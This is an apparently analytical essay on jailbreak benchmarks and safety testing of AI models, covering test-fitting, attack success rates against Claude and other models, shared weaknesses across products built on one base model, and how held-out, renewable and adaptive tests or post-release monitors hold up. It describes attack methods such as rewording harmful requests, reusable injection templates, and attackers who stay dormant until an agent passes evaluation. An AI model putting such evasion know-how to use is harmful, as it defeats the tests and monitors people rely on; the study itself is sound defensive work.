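Anyone can learn from public test sets and published jailbreaks, whereas an attacker who studies refusals learns about only one model. This shared information could lead to crowding like that among quant funds in August 2007. Developers seem to defend better against well-known attacks than against new ones. Attackers also copy each other, but a popular method seldom works for long. Crowding looks most dangerous where many companies build products on the same model, because those products are likely to fail on the same jailbreaks.

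### A few public test sets

Much of the research on safeguards uses the same few collections of harmful requests. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, counted more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or one of the main test sets derived from them. They also found more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-copies of others. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies, so a high score can reflect fewer separate successes than it seems to.

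Many of these requests also use openly criminal language that real attackers would avoid. When Golchin and Wetter removed the obvious wording but kept the harmful aim, the average attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 3.9% to 87.5% across ten models. A developer could therefore do well on the original test by teaching a model to recognise a style of writing.

Using several benchmarks may not help much. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) examines five prominent ones, including JailbreakBench, and all five take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies. If those policies omit a kind of misuse, all five benchmarks may omit it too.

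Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of test-fitting in ten guard models, which classify prompts as harmful or harmless for a larger model. The study used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on the public prompts, the highest of the ten, but only 33.8% on the new ones.

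Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. The number of harmless prompts therefore does not explain the drop, although the public set had about 500, which were easy for most of the guards, and the new set had only ten.

Young wrote the new prompts to be subtler, so they may simply have been harder. Difficulty alone should have left the best guards ahead, but Qwen3Guard fell from first place to fifth among the nine guards with both scores listed. The two guards that did best on the new prompts each misjudged more than a third of the harmless prompts, so they may have caught some harmful ones by flagging prompts indiscriminately. Young could not establish whether any guard had been trained on the public prompts.

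Researchers who study image classifiers have known about this problem for longer. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reviews nine sources, most of them about image classifiers, and lists eight assumptions they rely on without testing. Talluri considers one the most consequential, the assumption that a fixed set of attacks represents safety. If that assumption is false, leaderboard rankings hold only until someone finds a new attack. In a 2020 study that Talluri cites, researchers retested more than 50 defended classifiers with a stronger set of attacks. All but one were less robust than reported, often by more than ten percentage points. That set then became the fixed test behind a public leaderboard.

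Defences for language models have a similar record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of them over 90% of the time. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on Claude

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, June 2026) found the same gap in much newer products. Franco tested Claude Fable 5 and an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An uncensored open-weight model served as the attacker, with access only to the replies. Some attacks were fixed in advance, while others changed the request after each refusal. Three models from different companies judged every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least two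 confirmed it.

| Kind of attack | Success against Opus 4.8 | Success against Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adaptive search | 11.5% | 6.1% |
| Second adaptive search | 8.0% | 4.3% |
| One rewording, no feedback | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Fixed, well-documented attacks | 0.18% | 0.04% |

The second adaptive search covered only some of the requests, so its figures are less comparable than the others.

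The percentages overstate the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks because they count attempts. Franco tried six fixed attacks on each request, and 85 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, involving at most 1.1% of the requests. The strongest adaptive search succeeded on 901 requests, still more than ten times as many. It usually succeeded within the first one or two steps, so a longer search would have gained the attacker little.

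Failure rates also varied by type of harm. Under the strongest search, Opus 4.8 failed on 27.6% of child safety requests, 14.7% of those about crime and economic harm, and 11.4% of those about cybersecurity. Fable 5's rates for the same categories were 13.7%, 3.2% and 0.4%. Fable 5 did almost as badly as Opus 4.8 on the category that includes hate speech and harassment (10.2% against 11.7%).

Anthropic therefore seems to have largely stopped the well-documented attacks in the test from working. Franco tested no earlier models, so the study cannot show when Anthropic did this or whether it trained on public examples. The adaptive searches also had feedback and several tries at each request, so they would probably have succeeded more often than fixed attacks even on a model whose developer had never seen a public test.

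Franco later revised the study, partly because one of the three judges had accepted at least 99% of the successes it reviewed. The revision used five judges and required four to agree. Under that rule, the strongest search succeeded on about 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5% of requests to Fable 5. Most of Fable 5's remaining advantage came from attempts that got no reply. Among attempts that did get one, the success rates were 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5.

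The revision also covers Fable 5.1, the next release. Under the strongest search, its failure rate on child safety was 5.5%, about half Fable 5's. But its overall failure rate rose to 8.75%, and the success rate of attacks using a single rewording rose from 0.4% to 7.6%. Anthropic may have concentrated on child safety because it was a known weakness, though it could have found that weakness in its own tests. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increases but not the improvement on child safety. Franco did not repeat the fixed attacks, so it is unclear whether the old fixes still hold.

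### Why a popular jailbreak stops working

The more people use a jailbreak, the sooner the model's developer is likely to notice it. Many similar requests appear in the developer's logs, or someone posts the method where staff can read it. The developer can then train a filter on those examples and apply it to every user at once. A method that worked 80% of the time on Monday may rarely work on Tuesday, even for an attacker who had used it only once.

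Suppose a developer notices a jailbreak after 1,000 uses and needs another week to block it. If ten people each use it five times a day, it lasts 27 days and they get 1,350 uses. If 500 people use it at the same rate, it lasts just over seven days, but they get 18,500 uses. Each attacker gets 37 uses instead of 135, while the public faces far more attacks. Blocking the jailbreak a day after noticing it would cut the 18,500 uses to 3,500.

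Attackers thus have a reason to keep a good method secret, as funds did with a profitable trade. But the returns on a crowded trade shrink gradually, while a jailbreak may work at full strength until the developer blocks it. Researchers then learn less from a test based on that method, because the model now scores well on it.

Forum users have reported that working jailbreaks usually lasted only a few days or a week. Those reports and Franco's low rates for fixed attacks both fit this account, but neither study measured how the number of users affected the time to a patch.

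Attackers can also reuse one method on many targets. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. Sixty-three of the successful attacks were nearly identical and came from one participant. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. Successes against two of the models rose sharply when participants found templates that worked broadly.

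Blocking a particular attack text does not necessarily stop other attacks that use the same approach. Researchers had been discussing some of the competition's most successful types of manipulation for years. Developers may therefore look well defended against every published example of an approach that still works. The organisers now repeat the competition with new scenarios, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the partners.

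### One weakness in many products

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models support products in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a single flaw could affect products across all of them. Developers first train a language model on a large body of text to produce a base model, then train it further, including in what to refuse. Several companies can start from the same base model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of how far models built on the same base share jailbreaks.

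Chang and colleagues started with 75 small base models, three trained on each of 25 collections of text. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on all 150 resulting models, then measured how closely the prompts' success rates correlated between models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models had the same pattern of weaknesses.

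| What the two models share | Correlation | Prompts that reliably break one and also reliably break the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same text, but separate base models | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A prompt counts as reliable here if it gets past the model at least 90% of the time. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same in 67% of pairs with a shared base model, but in 27% of pairs that shared only the text.

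An attacker who breaks one product therefore has a good chance of breaking another built on the same base model. The figures may overstate that chance for real products, because companies give a shared base model different safety training, while Chang and colleagues varied only the order of the examples. Their models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Separate base models offer less protection against the strongest jailbreaks than the correlations suggest. The most effective tenth of prompts against one model worked about 92% as often on a model trained on different text. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*) likewise found that a jailbreak is more likely to work on a second model if it was strong against the first and if the two models represent text in similar ways. Training one model to imitate another's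 harmless answers made jailbreaks carry over more often. Companies that train on the output of a competitor's model may therefore copy some of that model's weaknesses.

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a competition that included models from nine companies, and reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks taken from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Someone who can break the most resistant model can therefore probably break many others, but an attack that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one. These were attacks on agents, not ordinary jailbreaks, and all the models are now old.

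Guard models also share weaknesses. In Young's tests, 291 prompts defeated at least seven of the ten guards. If the guards had failed independently at the rates Young measured, about 140 prompts would have done so. Some of the excess must come from prompts that are hard for any guard, so the excess does not prove that similar training caused the failures. None of these studies counts how many products use each guard model, which would determine how much harm one failure could do.

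### Do several safeguards fail together?

How well several layers of safeguards work together depends on the correlation between their failures, ρ. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that get past each safeguard on its own, then:

share that gets past both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two safeguards each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5%.

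In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on two older open models. They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through. For comparison, they repeated the same attack on a model with no safeguards, and the results of two runs had a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from that. Much of the overlap arose because some requests got through easily whichever safeguard was in place.

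The measurements were too imprecise to show whether any pair of safeguards shared a weakness specific to that pair. But in every comparison precise enough to judge, combining the safeguards' separate scores made the system look safer than it was, which is a reason to test the whole system.

Adding copies of the same safeguard helps even less. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues this about AI monitors built on one model. If that model cannot recognise 5% of attacks, a hundred such monitors will miss the same 5%. The argument is theoretical, but the results for shared base models make it plausible.

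Buying from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more often their errors matched, even across companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would give the same right answer and both be marked wrong.

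Forecasting has no such answer key, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) still found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading companies' models, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company.

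These three studies measured ordinary mistakes and market behaviour, so they cannot show that safeguards fail together. They are more directly relevant to how safety tests are graded. Franco's judges came from different companies, as is common, but they may still have made some of the same mistakes.

### How far August 2007 is a guide

AI companies may share a hidden risk, as the funds did in August 2007. A company can test its own product without knowing which competitors use the same base model or guard, or whether a jailbreak for a competitor's product would also work on its own. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* therefore recommends testing to what extent models fail together, much as financial regulators look for risks that many firms share.

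The forced selling of 2007 has no clear counterpart here, because a successful attack on one product does not weaken the safeguards of another. An attacker who stops using a jailbreak helps those who still use it, because the developer takes longer to notice it.

A repair might be the closest equivalent to a forced sale. If the maker of a downloadable guard model releases a corrected version, attackers can compare it with the old one and may find a weakness in products that still use the old version. This is harder than with ordinary software because a model's weights are difficult to interpret. Companies using the old version can also protect themselves by installing the correction.

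## Which tests stay informative when attackers adapt?

A test of safeguards stays informative if its result still describes the model, and the risk to the public, after developers and attackers have read it. No single design achieves this. Keeping tests secret or renewing them mainly stops developers from fitting their models to the questions. Tests that measure an attacker's effort are more informative about people who keep trying, and only measures that cover many models account for attackers who switch from one model to another.

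### Secret questions

The simplest protection against test-fitting is a held-out test, whose items the tester keeps from developers. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry nonprofit MLCommons, has over 24,000 prompts in each language, covering 12 kinds of hazard. Developers can practise on 12,000 of the prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other 12,000 for the official test. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that does much better on the practice prompts has probably learned them.

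Secret prompts become less informative over time, because they leak into training data and newer models learn to pass them all. MLCommons (2026) cites an independent review of 26 AI benchmarks in which the median score for longevity was 5 out of 100. Its own AILuminate scored 75, but MLCommons expects the benchmark to degrade too. It is therefore building a system that replaces prompts when the data show they have stopped working, instead of on fixed dates. MLCommons will consider retiring a prompt if every model passes it, if it no longer separates safer models from less safe ones, or if its results duplicate those of other prompts. The statistical methods come from school and medical exams, where examiners estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones.

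Running a secret test can expose its prompts to the developer being tested. Thousands of harmful prompts from an ordinary account would set off the developer's abuse detection, so MLCommons arranges approved channels with developers. The developer then knows which traffic is the test and could keep a copy. Until recently, testers relied on contracts and promises not to log the prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical solution that Google DeepMind tried in August 2026. A Gemini Flash Lite model processed the test prompts in a sealed computing environment, which hid the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the prompts came from unpublished sets belonging to MLCommons and Singapore's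 AI Safety Institute.

Keeping the prompts secret keeps the test fair, but it doesn't make them resemble what attackers do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when the prompts included jailbreaks. MLCommons has a separate draft benchmark that measures how much a model's safety drops under jailbreak attacks.

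AILuminate's coarse grades hide some information that would help an attacker. A model is graded "Good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many harmful responses as a reference system. If the reference system fails on 2% of prompts, models that fail on 1.1% and 2.9% get the same grade. Attackers could still use a "Poor" grade, which means more than three times as many harmful responses as the reference system, to find a weak model.

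### How much a leaderboard gives away

A developer who submits many versions of a filter to a secret test and sees an exact score each time can learn something about the hidden answers from small differences between the scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a remedy for this problem in machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and a public leaderboard ranks them.

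The Ladder works as follows, with an error rate as the score:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, such as one percentage point, and announces the first submission's error rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
2. The organiser scores each later submission on the same secret data but keeps the result private for the moment.
3. If the new error rate is lower than the announced best by more than the margin, the organiser announces it, again rounded.
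4. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old best.

Suppose a developer submits six versions of a filter, and the margin is one point.

| Version | Error rate on the secret prompts | What the Ladder shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | 20% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 20% |
| 3 | 18.7% | 19% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 19% |
| 5 | 17.6% | 18% |
| 6 | 21.0% | 18% |

Version 2 is better than version 1, but the developer learns only that version 2 did not get below 19%. An ordinary leaderboard would have given the developer six exact figures instead of three rounded ones.

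Blum and Hardt show that an attacker can climb a leaderboard without knowing anything about the problem. The attacker submits random sets of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each set that is kept does only slightly better than chance, but the small advantages add up. In their experiment, the leaderboard scored submissions on 4,000 of 12,000 hidden answers. An ordinary leaderboard showed the error rate falling steadily as the attacker made more submissions, while the same submissions did no better than a coin toss on the other 8,000 answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) reports a similar simulation with 1,000 hidden answers, in which apparent accuracy rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

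This attack achieves little against the Ladder, because each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck. With k submissions and n hidden answers, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the participant uses. The attack makes an ordinary leaderboard's error grow like √(k/n). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions therefore raises the bound on the Ladder's error by about 26% and the ordinary leaderboard's error tenfold.

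The Ladder does little harm to honest participants. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, only a few places in the top ten changed, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

The Ladder can't remove the effect of luck. Suppose a developer submits 100 filters, each with a true error rate of 20%, to a test with 1,000 prompts. If the filters make independent mistakes, the lowest measured error rate will be about 16.8%, and the Ladder will probably show 17%. Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can avoid this general kind of error, which shrinks only as the test gets larger.

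Zheng found a more practical weakness. The Ladder limits what each account learns, so a participant with many accounts can learn much more, and one who opens a new account for every submission can learn about as much as from an ordinary leaderboard. An AI developer could do the same by submitting variants under several names. Blum and Hardt also describe a stricter version that compares every new submission with the scores already on the board, whoever sent it. By Zheng's rule of thumb, guaranteeing a precision of ten percentage points takes about 1,000 hidden answers and one point takes about a million, so 12,000 secret prompts would guarantee about four points. These figures assume the worst case, and most developers are not trying to reconstruct the test.

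The Ladder protects against overfitting by limiting what developers learn about the questions. It doesn't prevent displacement, because it still publishes the information about models that attackers use to choose targets. In the earlier example, it would report about 2% for model A and 20% for model B, and attackers would move to B as before. The Ladder also shows only the best version so far, which hardly matters in a competition but is a drawback for safety. After version 6 in the table, the public would still see 18%, even if the developer had released version 6. A safety leaderboard would have to rate each released version separately.

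### Tests rebuilt from fresh attacks

Testers can also replace the questions faster than developers can learn them. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automated this in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They began with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and ran existing attack methods on four small open models to produce a large pool of jailbreak prompts. They then tried the prompts on all four models and kept the 500 that worked on the most models. Every model gets the same final test, so the results are comparable, and anyone can rerun the process to get a new edition.

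Against ten models that had played no part in building the test, the 500 selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts drawn at random from the pool and 18.4% for the original HarmBench requests. Prompts that work on several small models therefore tend to work on larger and newer ones, including OpenAI's o1. Zhang and colleagues state that every held-out model in their wider comparison failed on more than 60% of the prompts, but one of their tables gives 7% for a specially hardened version of Llama 3.

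A test can also be too effective to compare models well, because scores bunch together when nearly every prompt succeeds against nearly every model. With the 500 most successful prompts, the test clearly separated 71% of pairs of models and left out 45 of the 200 harmful requests. Choosing the best prompts for each request in turn covered all 200 requests and separated 84% of pairs, though the average success rate fell to 73.3%. A regulator who wants to compare products would prefer this second method.

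A renewable test should, above all, rank models the same way in each new edition. Zhang and colleagues built a new edition with none of the original prompts, and it put the ten models in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Four of the 45 possible pairs of models reversed order. The difference between neighbouring ranks means little, but the broad order seems to hold even when every prompt is replaced.

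However, each edition's new prompts may still use old attack methods, and a developer can run the same published process and train on the results. The model might then resist those methods in general, which would be a real improvement, but still fail against a method that nobody had added. The prompts are also fixed before a model is tested. Well-documented fixed attacks hardly worked on Claude Fable 5 in Franco's tests, so a set built today from small open models might reveal few weaknesses in the best-protected products.

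### Success against effort

If a tester allows ten attempts, the attack success rate is the same for a model that fails on the first attempt as for one that fails on the tenth. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore plots the success rate against the amount of computing used so far in the attack. This total includes all computing by the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge that checks the answers. The paper's main summary figure is the amount of computing needed to succeed on half of the requests.

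The table shows results for three kinds of attack on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in trillions of calculations per request. Template attacks insert the request into prewritten text that disguises it. Refinement attacks use a second model to rewrite the request after each refusal. Gradient attacks use the target's weights to search for a string of characters that makes it comply.

| Model size (parameters) | Template | Refinement | Gradient |
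|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |

Someone who tested only with gradient attacks would conclude that the largest model was 20 times as hard to break as the smallest. But a sensible attacker would use templates, which took only 2.8 times as much effort on the largest model as on the smallest and still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten attempts. The figure to publish is therefore the effort required by the easiest attack, which may change when someone invents an easier one.

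Extra safety training had uneven effects on Qwen3-4B. Template attacks needed about 16% more computing against the safety-trained version, but gradient attacks reached a 50% success rate on that version and never did on the original. The computing needed for template attacks on the safety-trained version also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment the best protected and cybercrime among the worst. A regulator who saw only an average over all harms would miss this variation, but an attacker interested in cybercrime would soon discover the weaker protection.

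The attacks in this study needed little computing time. Even the gradient attacks took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics chip for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes each. All the models were small and open, with no more than 8 billion parameters, and no attack was adapted to a particular defence. The results are good evidence that the choice of attack can change the conclusion, but they do not show how much computing time it takes to break a leading product.

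Computation is also hard to measure for closed models, because their developers do not usually disclose how many calculations an answer takes. *Fair ASR* (2026) points this out and instead compares attacks by the number of calls to the target model. Calls are easy to count, and they matter to attackers who face a rate limit or could lose their account. But counting calls leaves out the computation used to plan each one, so it understates the total used by attackers with large computers of their own.

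*TRACE* (2026) calculates the effort per successful attack by dividing the average effort per request by the success rate. If attacks on a defended model average 18 calls per request and succeed on 30% of requests, each success takes an average of 60 calls. If attacks on the same model without its defence average 4 calls and succeed on 80% of requests, each success takes 5, so the defence makes attackers use 12 times as many calls per success.

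Such an average can badly mislead when harms differ. Suppose a tester allows 20 calls per request, and a model complies on the first call for three requests in ten and never for the rest. The average is 14.3 calls per request, or about 48 per success, but someone who wants an answer to one of those three requests needs only one call.

### Attackers who adapt within a stated budget

Tests that use fixed attacks leave out what a determined person would do after a refusal. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break defences that had looked almost unbeatable in earlier tests. A test with an adaptive attacker has no fixed questions for developers to learn, and the attacker can respond to whatever developers have changed since the last round.

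A test's result depends heavily on how long the attacker may continue. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared attacks that unfold over a conversation, first with up to 50 interactions and then with a smaller budget that was the same for every method. Three methods lost much of their success under the smaller budget, because they rely on restarting with another strategy or going back when a conversation leads nowhere. Two others changed comparatively little. Without a common budget, a tester could easily mistake the effect of extra interactions for a better attack method.

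*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) gives a clear way to report such tests. It limits the number of strategies and the number of turns for each, then estimates the chance that the attacker succeeds within those limits. Readers can see what the result covers, and other testers can repeat the test with higher limits.

Testing at one attack budget is not enough, because the ranking of models can change as the budget grows. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the original version of Qwen3-4B resisted refinement attacks better than the safety-trained version when attackers had little compute, but worse when they had more. Testers should therefore publish results across the full range of budgets, and state what feedback the attacker received and whether the developer could ban the attacker's account.

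The budget also limits which attackers a test result applies to. In one of Anthropic's tests, the automated attacker gets 400 calls, while the UK AI Security Institute's search against filters took hundreds of thousands. A good result at 400 calls is useful evidence about casual misusers and small criminal businesses, but little evidence about a skilled group that can search for weeks. Even with a larger budget, a human tester or an attacking model may miss a method that a real attacker will find.

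### Should testers announce what they will test?

Testers can't cover every kind of harm, so someone has to decide which kinds to test and whether to tell developers in advance. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) analysed this choice for schools, using speeding drivers as the model. If the police announce which stretches of road they will watch, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep the locations secret, drivers face the same small chance of a fine on every road. They then slow down everywhere if the fine multiplied by that chance is more than speeding is worth to them, and keep speeding everywhere if it is less.

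Secrecy is therefore better than announcing what a test covers only when it is strong enough to change behaviour. Lazear concludes that schools should announce the exact requirements of a test to pupils who find learning hard, who might otherwise give up on the whole subject. More able pupils do better with a vague syllabus, because they will study all of it.

The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding which harms to defend against. Suppose there are 100 kinds of harm, a tester can examine ten, and a proper defence against each kind costs the developer £100,000. The developer defends against a kind of harm only if the expected loss from failing the test for it exceeds £100,000. The tester could announce the ten, keep them secret, or announce a shortlist of 40 and secretly draw the ten from it.

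| Loss from failing one test | Ten announced | Ten secret | Secret ten from a shortlist of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million | 10 defended | 100 defended | 40 defended |
| £500,000 | 10 defended | None | 40 defended |
| £50,000 | None | None | None |

With complete secrecy, each kind of harm has a 10% chance of being tested. The expected loss is then £200,000 if the developer stands to lose £2 million, which justifies every defence, but only £50,000 if it stands to lose £500,000, which justifies none. In the £500,000 case, the shortlist raises the chance of a test to 25% and the expected loss to £125,000, so the developer defends against every harm on the shortlist.

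The shortlist resembles a police crackdown. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that short, random periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime. Concentrating surveillance on a few people deters them, even when the same effort spread over everyone might deter nobody. Testers have an advantage over police because a safeguard can stay in place after the shortlist changes, whereas drivers speed up again when a crackdown ends. A new shortlist each year might eventually cover most harms if developers kept the old defences.

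The model assumes that developers care only about the test. They also fear lawsuits and bad publicity after real misuse, and many want to prevent the harm for its own sake, so they would defend against some harms without any test. The model also counts all harms equally. If ten of the 100 kinds could kill thousands of people and the rest could not, a tester would do well to announce those ten every year and choose the others at random. Lazear's advice about costly learners also supports announcing harms that are unusually expensive to defend against, because a small chance of a test would not persuade a developer to pay for the defense.

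Attackers can also read a published shortlist. If it covers 40 of 100 kinds of harm, they learn which 60 the developer has less reason to defend against this year. Keeping the selection secret avoids this, but only while the penalties are high enough to keep developers defending against all 100. Secrecy also doesn't stop attackers from taking the same request to another company's model.

### The cheapest route through any model

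To account for displacement, a tester can assume that attackers will switch models and measure the whole market. The tester then measures how hard it is to get harmful help from the weakest model available to the attacker, rather than from each model separately. In the example with models A and B, the average success rate rose when attackers moved, although neither model had changed. The success rate on B, the weaker model, stayed the same until its developer repaired it.

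The cost estimates by Timm and colleagues roughly approximate this measure. Outside biology, Grok 4.5 had all the lowest estimates among the four models, at $102 to $206. If SpaceXAI alone had matched Anthropic's safeguards, the lowest estimates would have been Gemini's, only about two to three times as high. If Google had then matched them too, the lowest estimates would have risen above $14,200. Google's change would have protected the public far more than SpaceXAI's, which a ranking of individual models doesn't show.

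Measuring only what it costs an attacker to get a model's help is not enough, because models differ in what they can do. Suppose help from a strong, well-protected model is worth $10,000 to an attacker but costs $14,200 to obtain. Help from a weakly protected model is worth $6,000 and costs $100, and help from a downloadable model is worth $1,000 and costs nothing. The attacker gains the most, $5,900, by using the weakly protected model. If its developer raises the cost above $5,000, the downloadable model becomes the best option, with a gain of $1,000. The developers of the two protected models can't reduce that gain further by improving their safeguards, and it will rise as downloadable models improve.

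A government could publish a figure like this without naming the weakest model, so attackers would learn little about which one to target. But the figure gives most companies no reason to improve. If Anthropic doubled the cost of breaking Claude, the market's lowest cost would stay the same, and customers would see no difference between Claude and Grok. Flaws in the underlying tests, including any test-fitting, would also affect the figure. It could be too high if an attacker can combine models, getting the harmless parts of a task from a strong one and the rest from a weak one.

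### What a finite test cannot certify

All these designs assume that attackers behave during the test roughly as they will later. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who can tamper with what an AI agent reads but does nothing until the agent has passed its test. During the test, the agent looks exactly like one that nobody is attacking, so no analysis of the results can reveal the danger.

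Singh calculates how much harm this allows. Suppose an agent that nobody is attacking passes the test with a probability of at least 1 − γ, and then carries out H tasks without further inspection. If it fails on a share p of tasks normally and v under attack, then:

expected extra failures ≥ H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

With 1,000 tasks, failure rates of 1% and 30%, and a 95% chance of passing, the attacker can expect at least 275 extra failures. The formula doesn't include the test's length, so a longer or stricter test helps only if it makes agents less likely to pass, including those that nobody is attacking.

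An experiment with a simulated banking agent supported this. All 48 agents passed their tests. Singh then gave each one the same four tasks twice, once with the attack and once without. The agents broke the security rules in 96 of 192 tasks under attack and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it. Hiding the end of the test did not fully solve the problem. A language model acting as the attacker received only unreliable hints about whether the test was over, but its average estimate of the chance that it was over rose from 7% during the test to 74% afterwards. When the hints were meaningless, the estimate rose from 14% to 49%.

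Sample size also limits what a test can detect, even if attackers don't wait. In one of Singh's simulated robot tasks, the robot fails 45% of the time without an attack, and the test had room for 40 trials. Ruling out a rise of one percentage point would take about 22,942 trials on average, and ruling out a two-point rise would take about a quarter as many.

Someone who has found a jailbreak for a chatbot also has a reason to wait, since using it before or during the developer's tests would help the developer block it. Anyone can tell from the release date when the main tests are over. But a safety score doesn't certify a model permanently, and the developer can keep monitoring the model and repair or withdraw it.

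Singh tested continued monitoring with the same kind of banking agent. A monitor checked the result of every task and permanently shut the agent down when violations became too frequent to be due to chance. The attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. Over 24 planned tasks, average violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81, and the monitor raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack. Part of the reduction came from the shutdowns, which left agents completing only about 12 tasks on average. Violations per completed task fell less, from 50% to about 31%. The monitor also depended on a trustworthy record of every violation. An AI company may never learn what a user did with an answer, and if the answer helped with a weapon, even a shutdown after the first violation may be too late.

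### The designs compared

| Design | Developers fit the test | Attackers change method | Attackers move to another target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Protects until prompts leak or go stale | Little protection | None, though coarse grades hide small differences |
| The Ladder | Protects, unless one developer uses many accounts | None | None |
| Tests rebuilt from fresh attacks | Protects, unless developers train on the same attack methods | Covers only the methods that testers have added | None |
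| Success against effort | Depends on the prompts and attacks used | Covers attackers who spend more, but not cheaper new methods | None, and a price list may guide attackers |
| Adaptive attackers with a stated budget | Protects, since there are no fixed attacks to learn | Covers what the test attacker can find within the budget | None |
| Random choice of harms | Protects if failing a test costs enough | None | Discourages moves to untested harms, but not to other models |
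| Cheapest route through any model | Depends on the tests behind it | Depends on the tests behind it | Allows for moves between the models it covers |
| Monitoring after release | Doesn't rely on a fixed test | Protects if the developer can detect the harm in time | Only between models that someone monitors |

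## Who should see which results?

Testing a safeguard produces a method of attack, transcripts of the harmful answers, a success rate and perhaps a comparison with other models. A developer needs the method to fix the model, but a buyer needs only the comparison. A tester can therefore publish only some of these results, or give different readers different versions.

### Six ways to release a result

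| What the tester releases | Attackers | Buyers | Developers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail, including the method | Get a working attack | Can check the claims | Can start a repair, but have to race attackers | Is exposed until the repair |
| Summary scores | Learn which models are weak | Can compare products | Feel pressure, but can't repair a model from a score | Can see neglect, but may suffer from displacement |
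| Broad bands | See only large differences | See only large differences | Gain little from small improvements | Gets a rough warning |
| Details after a repair | Get a method that should no longer work | Don't know about the flaw in the meantime | Get time, which they may waste | Gains if the repair is quick |
| Results for unnamed models | Have to find the weak model themselves | Can't choose a safer product | Escape blame | Learns about the industry as a whole |
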